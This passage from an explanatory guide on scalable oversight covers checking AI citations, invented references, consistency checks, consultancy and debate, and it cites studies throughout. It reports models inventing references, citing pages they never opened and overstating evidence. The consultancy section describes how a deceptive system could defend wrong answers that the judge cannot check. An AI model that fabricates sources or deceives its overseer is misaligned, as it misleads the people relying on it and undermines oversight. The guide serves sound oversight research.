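All six premises are then true with probability 0.977⁶ = 0.87, and the premises and inferences all hold in 0.87 × 0.864 = 75% of accepted arguments. However, only 22% of arguments pass all ten checks. The calculation assumes that false premises usually fail their checks, which depends on how much the overseer checks.

### What makes a citation good enough

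A full citation check covers five questions:

- Does the source exist, with the title, authors and address given?
- Does it support the statement that cites it?
- Is it reliable on this subject?
- Is it typical of the evidence, or did the system pick it because it agrees?
- Does it cover the whole claim, including how general and how certain the claim is?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

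An answer can cite sources that exist and support its claims, and still fail every other check. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) discusses an AI research assistant's report on two ways of generating pictures. In one, a model builds a picture by predicting small units, called tokens, one after another. The other, diffusion, starts from random noise and refines it step by step. The report concluded that tokens looked more promising than an approach centred on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. One of its sources was the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. That paper exists, and Emu3 did beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, in the paper's evaluation by human judges.

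An overseer who stopped there would accept the conclusion and miss three problems with it. The paper introduces Emu3, so its authors had a stake in the result. The evidence is also selective, because a table in the same paper gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on an automated test called GenEval, and results in another paper the assistant cited limit the conclusion. And a comparison of two models is too narrow to show which general approach has more promise. The narrower statement that Emu3 did better with human judges and worse on GenEval would have avoided nearly all of these objections.

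### Verified quotations and atomic claims

Early systems made the first two questions easier to answer. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, copied passages and cited them in its answer. Human raters could then judge the answer from the passages without doing the research themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached an exact quotation to its answer, and the software allowed only text that appeared in the source. Researchers later used verified quotations in debates whose judges had not read the disputed text. An exact quotation shows that the words are in the source, but the overseer still has to decide whether they support the claim and whether the surrounding text changes their meaning.

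One quotation rarely supports every claim in a paragraph. FActScore, a 2023 method that Zhang and colleagues summarise, splits a text into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and checks each against a source of knowledge. For example, the sentence "Voyager 2 flew past Neptune on 25 August 1989 and is the only spacecraft to have visited it" claims that the flyby happened, that it happened on that date, and that no other spacecraft has visited Neptune. A page about the flyby can confirm the first two claims, but the third needs a source that covers every mission to Neptune.

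Splitting a text into atomic facts can also hide an error. Singha Roy and colleagues give the example of a report that claimed three techniques, used together, would keep a very large AI model fast. The cited papers showed that each technique can reduce computation in some settings, but none had tried all three at once. Every atomic fact might pass, because the error is in inferring a joint result from three separate ones. The overseer can catch that error with a step check.

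To find such gaps automatically, Singha Roy and colleagues have two language models read every source the report cites. One collects passages that support a conclusion, and the other looks for passages that limit or contradict it. A third model compares the conclusion with these passages and scores it from 1 (matches its evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). This method exposes selective use of the cited sources, but it can't detect contrary evidence in sources the report doesn't cite.

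### Invented references

Whether a source exists is the easiest of the five questions, yet many professionals have failed to ask it. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about material that AI invented, typically fake citations. With a few exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the list held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The company Vaquill reports that the list had grown to 2,184 by 10 October 2026. Some of the increase may come from judges looking harder, and the list omits fakes that nobody noticed.

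*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of scientific papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before language models spread as a baseline and counted only the excess. Their data ended in August, so the full-year estimate assumes that the trend continued through December. By August 2025, the excess ranged from about 0.2% of references in biology preprints to 1.9% on SSRN, a server for papers in social science, law and the humanities.

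Estimates of the number of invented references depend heavily on what counts as invented. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that found only 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million in biomedical papers. The audit covered only references with an identifying number, so it missed invented references without one. It counted a reference as fabricated if the number led to a different paper and the title appeared in none of the major databases. Even under this strict definition, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

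Searching for titles misses fake references that use a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one in a computing-education paper that named the right conference but listed prominent researchers who had not written the cited work. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used a much stricter check, counting any mismatch with the record in PubMed, an index of medical papers, as an error. Only 49% of the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines were fully correct, but the rest included typing mistakes as well as serious errors.

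Zhao and colleagues found that most papers with invented references contain only a few among many real ones, so an overseer can't infer much about one reference from finding that several others are genuine. Real people named as authors in invented references have on average 69% more publications than authors in comparable real references, so a familiar name doesn't show that a reference is real. Reviewers and editors don't reliably catch invented references. When the researchers followed biology preprints into journals, 85% of the invented references were still there.

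Software can do part of the checking. Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and invented works.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
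| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Many false alarms came from trouble extracting references from PDF files and from gaps in the databases. False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references were invented and RefChecker performed as it did here, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 genuine ones. An overseer could safely skip the half it didn't flag, but would have to look up the rest.

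Web links are easier to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had never saved a copy. Ten models and research assistants, most of them from 2024 and 2025, invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The researchers then gave three models a link-checking program and let them correct their answers to 435 questions, which reduced the share of dead links to below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less because it kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

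### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can link to a real page that doesn't support the sentence it accompanies. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to measure this problem in medical answers, and doctors' independent assessments supported its results. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in research reports with web citations. Singha Roy and colleagues applied their stricter test to conclusions drawn from several sources.

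| Study | Material | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 7 models, 800 medical questions, 58,000 pairs of statement and source | The cited source does not support the statement | About 30% of statements for GPT-4o with web search |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 research questions | The cited page contradicts or lacks the stated facts, or the judge is uncertain | 23% to 61% for the 11 leading commercial models |
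| Singha Roy and colleagues | 7 systems, about 5,700 conclusions | The conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the cited evidence | 23% to 93%, depending on the system and the set of questions |

In the medical study, nearly half of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one statement without full support. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, about 83% of five-statement responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.70⁵). The errors therefore probably cluster, and an overseer who finds one unsupported statement should check the others in the same answer more closely. Across all seven models, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support.

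Onweller and colleagues show why a quick look at a citation can mislead. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. An overseer who opens the link and skims the page will usually be satisfied, even when the cited number or date isn't there. But the error rates may be somewhat too high. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers counted it as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, although it may have applied only to the last. They also used a language model as judge, after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

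A long list of sources doesn't show that anyone has checked the claims. When Onweller and colleagues let models use their search tools up to 150 times instead of 2, the models' citations became less accurate. The share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

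Some AI systems don't open most of the pages they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, the models relied on short search-engine extracts, which often leave out a paper's caveats. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither change alone reduced overstatement nearly as much.

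The true rate of overstated conclusions is less certain. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions by hand, and one agreed with only 62% of the judge model's findings of material overstatement. The two also disagreed on many of the exact scores, since deciding whether a claim is too strong for its evidence takes judgement.

Systems often cite only one side of a contested question. *DeepTRACE* (2025) classed 55% of GPT-5's research-mode answers to such questions as one-sided, and 95% of Microsoft Copilot's. It also found that some systems listed sources they never cited in the text. Tools that search specialised collections make errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering.

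### Showing people the evidence or the verdict

An AI assistant can help the overseer check a claim by finding sources, explaining what they mean, or giving its own verdict. Explanations and verdicts save more time, but they make the overseer depend on the kind of system whose errors the overseer is supposed to catch.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 80 online workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had read the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

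People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They needed 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs but only 1.0 with the explanation. These averages don't show how people did when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
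| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than those who saw no evidence. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the source, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The last column matters most for an overseer, and average accuracy can hide it. If the model's verdicts were right 95% of the time and everything else stayed the same, readers of explanations would average 84% accuracy and readers of paragraphs 78%, even though readers of paragraphs would still be much better at catching the model's mistakes.

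Readers who did overrule a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labelled the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. A reader who knows nothing about Hughes can see that these facts support the claim. An overseer who reasons more reliably than the model can catch this kind of error, but that advantage helps only when the model's facts are right and its conclusion is wrong.

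*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a stronger assistant at Google DeepMind. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The assistant was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people working without it averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

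However, people were more accurate than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

The researchers then showed separate groups of people different parts of the assistant's output for these difficult sentences. Search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People with the quotations scored 79% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71% for people without help, and did no worse than the unassisted group when it was wrong. Groups that also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86% when the assistant was right but significantly below the unassisted group when it was wrong, so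 they showed no significant improvement overall.

The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who saw the quotations. Practice may account for part of that last gain, because people in this round could have taken part in earlier ones. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised people working without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing practised people the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Help that is useful to novices may therefore hinder people with more experience.

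A follow-up study suggests that the danger of showing answers extends beyond this task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and the behaviour of AI systems. One form of help showed people up to three candidate answers from a language model, with a short reason for each. On questions that the model got wrong on its own, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without this help and 20.6% with it. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points. The assistant could not search the web, so these results count against showing people unsupported answers, but not against showing them sources. The researchers caution that the comparison does not prove that the help caused the drop.

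These results favour showing the overseer the relevant passages first and withholding the system's verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Reading sources doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, since online research has also made people more confident in wrong answers.

### What checking costs

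Checking every citation in a long report is rarely practical. In the DeepMind study's second round, people rated about 14 sentences an hour. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers to background questions took 10 to 60 minutes per review. Rao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode produced an average of 113 links per question. Si and colleagues measured 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs already supplied. At that rate, checking one claim per link would take nearly five hours.

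Random sampling is a quick way to judge a report as a whole. If 40% of its citations fail to support their claims, five random checks will find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.60⁵ = 92%. If only 5% fail, the probability is 23%. But even if every sampled citation supports its claim, any particular unchecked one may not. An overseer with an hour should start with the claims that the conclusion depends on and those that would do the most harm if false, then use the remaining time for random checks.

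Atomic claims are easier to check than whole paragraphs, but there are more of them. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort, so more checks mean less effort for each. Splitting the work improves reliability only if each check becomes easier by enough to offset the reduced effort. An exact quotation with a page number helps because the overseer can spend the time judging the passage instead of looking for it.

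### Facts that no accessible source records

Some sources exist but cannot easily be opened. Rao and colleagues found that the link-checking program could not classify 10% to 20% of links because of paywalls, sites that block automated visitors and failed connections. When they tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that existed but blocked access. An overseer should treat a claim that cites an inaccessible source as unchecked, not false, and may need a library or a colleague with a subscription to get access.

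Other facts are not written down in the form the overseer needs. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The Wikipedia paragraphs named several tours but gave no total, and one participant who couldn't find a number accepted the claim. An overseer needs a complete source to check a count or a claim that something never happened. A citation also couldn't have shown why the doctor in the NHS study prescribed two strengths of ramipril, because only that doctor or another prescriber could explain it.

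Specialists can help even when none of them knows the full answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that cross several fields, where each possible answer belongs to one field. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without being able to name the disease. For each question, the method picks one possible answer at random and asks a specialist in its field whether it is right. If the specialist rejects it, the correct answer is still unknown but one wrong answer has been ruled out, and the paper shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from these rejections alone.

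Suppose the system answers correctly with probability A. When it is right, its answer can't be the one that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist ruled out one of those at random, so the system avoided it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). The overall share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected answer is therefore

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

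which rearranges to A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). If there are four possible answers and the system avoids the rejected one on 930 of 1,000 questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 79%.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the overseer needs more rejections. With K options and an accuracy of A, the overseer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections to match the precision of n correct answers. At an accuracy of 79%, that is about 3.5 times as many with four options and about 11 times as many with ten. The estimate is also sensitive to the specialists' mistakes. If 2% of the rejections in this example wrongly ruled out the correct answer, regardless of what the system had chosen, the estimate would drop from 79% to about 75%.

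Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, and also used the estimates to improve AI systems automatically. The method is less useful to an overseer who has a single answer to judge. The overseer can discard the system's answer if the specialist rules it out, but if the specialist rules out a different answer, the probability that the system is right rises only from 79% to 85% (0.79/0.93). Sending the system's answer to the specialist in that field is more useful, although the formula for overall accuracy no longer applies when the choice of specialist isn't random.

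## Questioning one system and comparing its answers

When no source settles a fact, an overseer can ask the system about it in several ways and compare the answers. Suppose the overseer needs to know whether a drug will have mostly left a patient's body 24 hours after a dose. In one conversation, the overseer asks for the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, and the system answers eight hours. In a separate conversation, the overseer asks what share of a dose remains after 24 hours, and the system answers 40%. But 24 hours is three half-lives, so only (1/2)³, or 12.5%, should remain. An overseer who knows no pharmacology can tell from this arithmetic that at least one answer is wrong.

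The overseer still doesn't know which answer is wrong, and both may be. The 40% figure would be correct if the half-life were about 18 hours, but not if it were eight. The contradiction also depends on the overseer's premise that the body removes a constant proportion of the drug each hour, which holds for most drugs but not for alcohol. And if the system had answered 12.5%, the two answers would have agreed even if the half-life was wrong, because the system could have calculated 12.5% from that half-life.

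Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the general form of a consistency check in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The overseer chooses questions x₁, x₂, … related by P, where P guarantees that their true answers are related by Q. If the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. Answers that satisfy Q can still all be wrong. An error that stays the same however the overseer asks produces no contradiction, so consistent answers don't rule it out.

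### Ways to bring out a contradiction

An overseer can ask for the relevant facts before revealing the question. In the example, that means asking for the drug's half-life before mentioning that a surgeon hopes the drug will be gone by tomorrow. The system then has no conclusion to fit the figure to, and the overseer has not yet read a conclusion that might persuade them. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues found this useful. They also turned each option of a multiple-choice question into a separate true-or-false question and asked it in a fresh conversation. If exactly one option is right and the system calls two or none of them true, it has made a mistake. The conversations need to be separate because a system that can see its earlier answer may stick to it.

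An overseer can easily check a comparison by also asking it in reverse. A system that tends to agree with the question may say yes to both "Does the body clear drug A faster than drug B?" and "Does the body clear drug B faster than drug A?", although both cannot be true. The overseer can also ask about something else that must be true if the first answer is correct. This works best when the system is unlikely to derive the second answer from the first, because a derived answer will agree with the first even if the first is wrong.

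Asking more questions doesn't always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same experiment in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange were less often right on factual questions, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations.

### Asking the same question again

The easiest check is to repeat the question, which exposes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a system always answers 800 out of 1,000 questions correctly. On another 100, each try is a coin toss between the right answer and one particular wrong answer. On the last 100, the system gives the same wrong answer every time. The overseer asks each question n times and accepts only unanimous answers. All n tries on a coin-toss question agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, and half of those unanimous answers are wrong.

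| Times asked | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% |
| 2 | 950 | 125 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 906 | 103 | 11.4% |
| 20 | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |

Asking the same question five times removes nearly all the random errors, but repeating it more often won't remove any of the 100 stable ones. Asking about a consequence of the answer might remove some. If the replies contradict 30% of the stable errors and none of the correct answers, adding this question to the 20 tries lowers the error rate to 70 in 870, or 8%.

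Comparing free-text answers requires a test of whether they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if all ten differ. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which a lay reader who saw only that answer would have no reason to doubt.

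Farquhar and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of older models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split them into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions afresh. The method can raise false alarms, for instance when some answers give a full date and others only the year. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help with systematic errors.

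*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models and separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because repeated errors show no disagreement, while some correct answers do. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Common misconceptions are also hard to catch this way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 on questions that people often get wrong, because models repeat the popular answer with confidence.

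### How well agreement predicts correctness in newer models

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 tries per question in each run. Agreement between repeated answers was only a weak guide to whether the majority answer was right, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, but in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of such high-agreement cases. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions was due to the position of the options in the list, so an overseer who repeats such a question should shuffle them.

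Unlike most current models, the GPT-4.1 models don't reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of that reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can run with it on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 61% to 74%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models got wrong in more than half of their tries, from 37% to 14% on average. The models therefore made fewer errors with reasoning on, but asking the same question repeatedly was less likely to expose the errors that remained.

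Strong models can give the same wrong answer every time they are asked. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models answered questions from a law-school admission test five times each. They gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions, and they repeated their few errors in every try. Repetition is more useful with small models, which gave five identical answers on only 35% to 45% of a larger set of questions from the same kind of test. Taking their most common answer raised their scores by about four to five percentage points. An overseer should stop and investigate when a model's answers disagree, and should treat agreement as weak evidence of correctness that depends on the model and the subject.

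### Testing a system with related questions

Asking a system related questions can expose stable errors, even when the system far outperforms its overseer. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Yet in some positions doing so changed Leela's estimate of the chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. A beginner who cannot judge the position can still see that at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong. Such large failures occurred in only about one in a thousand random positions, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many.

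The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. When they asked GPT-4 to predict future events, it strongly violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one in 11% of tests. It strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 59% of tests. When the researchers reworded questions, random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations, so repeating the same question would have missed most of them.

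Forecasts suit this kind of test because nobody can look up the answer yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A bettor could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

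Some checks predicted forecasting errors much better than others. The check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with forecasting error on two sets of questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the check on opposites. The comparison covered only a few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass the checks on opposites and rewordings by answering 50% to every question. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

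Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by examining the reasoning behind the answers. They used GPT-5.1 to forecast clusters of related questions, then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. This reduced the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) by 9.3% and inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. A contradiction therefore gives an overseer reason to compare the arguments for the two answers, which may reveal an invalid inference, rather than settle on a figure in between.

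Simple checks now find few inconsistencies. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models assigned consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models a harder test. Each model read a few records and then answered related questions in separate conversations. For example, it might give a 65% chance that a report is true. In other conversations, it might give a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance if the source is not. Those three figures imply a 78% chance that the report is true (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50), not 65%.

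GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, larger inconsistencies correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The direct answer was usually less accurate than the figure calculated from the parts for Gemini, but usually more accurate for Haiku and DeepSeek, so the overseer has no general rule for which to keep.

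The warning rarely appears in the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol was badly inconsistent in only 2 of 130 tests. Even where its answers were almost perfectly consistent, their average error was equivalent to about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Developers may also train models to be consistent, which would make passing these checks weaker evidence that a model can be trusted.

### Consultancy as a formal version of questioning

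Researchers study a longer form of questioning called consultancy. One system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the overseer may question it before giving a verdict. In most experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, so that an overseer can't score well by always agreeing.

Random assignment also makes consultancy a weak baseline for judging other methods. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and otherwise picks the only alternative. If the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, the judge is correct in (90% + 40%)/2 = 65% of cases. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the same judge is correct in 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 40% = 85% of cases, despite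 being no better at spotting errors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects that a debate with arguments for both sides will naturally beat a method that presents only the wrong side half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task under random assignment.

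Open consultancy is also a flawed measure, because a judge who believed everything would score 90% in the example, beating the judge who asks questions, while providing no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a method rewards honesty. Their score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a consultant defend it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing a consultant defend that one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate conversations.

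Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, also considered random assignment too weak a baseline. As Recchia and colleagues explain, Roger's version trains the consultant by rewarding it according to how likely the judge thinks its chosen answer is to be correct. If true answers are easier to defend, even a deceptive system gets a higher reward for choosing them. This incentive disappears when a false answer is just as convincing, as can easily happen when it rests on facts the judge can't check. A deceptive system could then choose the wrong answer every time. Kenton and colleagues use the term "open consultancy" without requiring Roger's training method.

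Asking questions can even make a judge easier to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 school mathematics problems. By their measure, letting the judge question a consultant rewarded honesty less than letting it read a single argument without asking anything, and less than giving it no help. The experiment was small, and the consultants were models instructed to defend a given answer. Zhang and colleagues note that human judges in consultancies also made many mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An overseer who doesn't know that the evidence exists is unlikely to ask for it, and a lone consultant defending the wrong answer has no reason to mention it.

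## Debate and independent criticism

Debate gives one system a reason to raise the evidence that another leaves out. The second system knows as much as the first and wins by showing that the first is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the protocol in five steps:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each system states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
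3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

### How an opponent finds the point that matters

Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had forgotten about passports might change their mind after every statement. The debate therefore continues after the judge first feels sure, and ends when one system has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

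The exchange stays short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice can't drop Alaska and propose Hawaii, because that would concede that Bob had found a good enough objection to her first answer. The systems also don't list everything relevant to the choice. If each makes its best statement at every turn, the line they pursue is evidence about all the lines they left out, just as a beginner can judge from one game which of two Go players is probably stronger.

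Debate can narrow a dispute about a large total to a single fact that the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each part, so she says that 15 primes lie below 50 and 11 lie from 50 to 99. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. She splits that range too, giving 6 primes up to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob disputes the 5. At least one of her counts must be wrong at every split, because two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total. After at most seven splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. If Alice ends up claiming that 95 is prime, the judge only has to notice that it is divisible by 5. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits.

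The dispute must end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the coin. Suppose one system says that patients should leave two hours between rilpivirine and an antacid, and the other says four. A verified quotation from the manufacturer's instructions would help a judge who knows no pharmacology, but more argument wouldn't. The opponent helps by knowing which of many facts is worth looking up.

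When a debate narrows to a single inference, the judge may not need to understand all its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater names the step that she says contains the first mistake. By calling it the first, she accepts everything before it, so she can't retreat to an earlier step if her objection fails. The judge then only has to decide whether that step follows from the earlier ones, as in a step check. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people can do this reliably when the step uses words they don't know.

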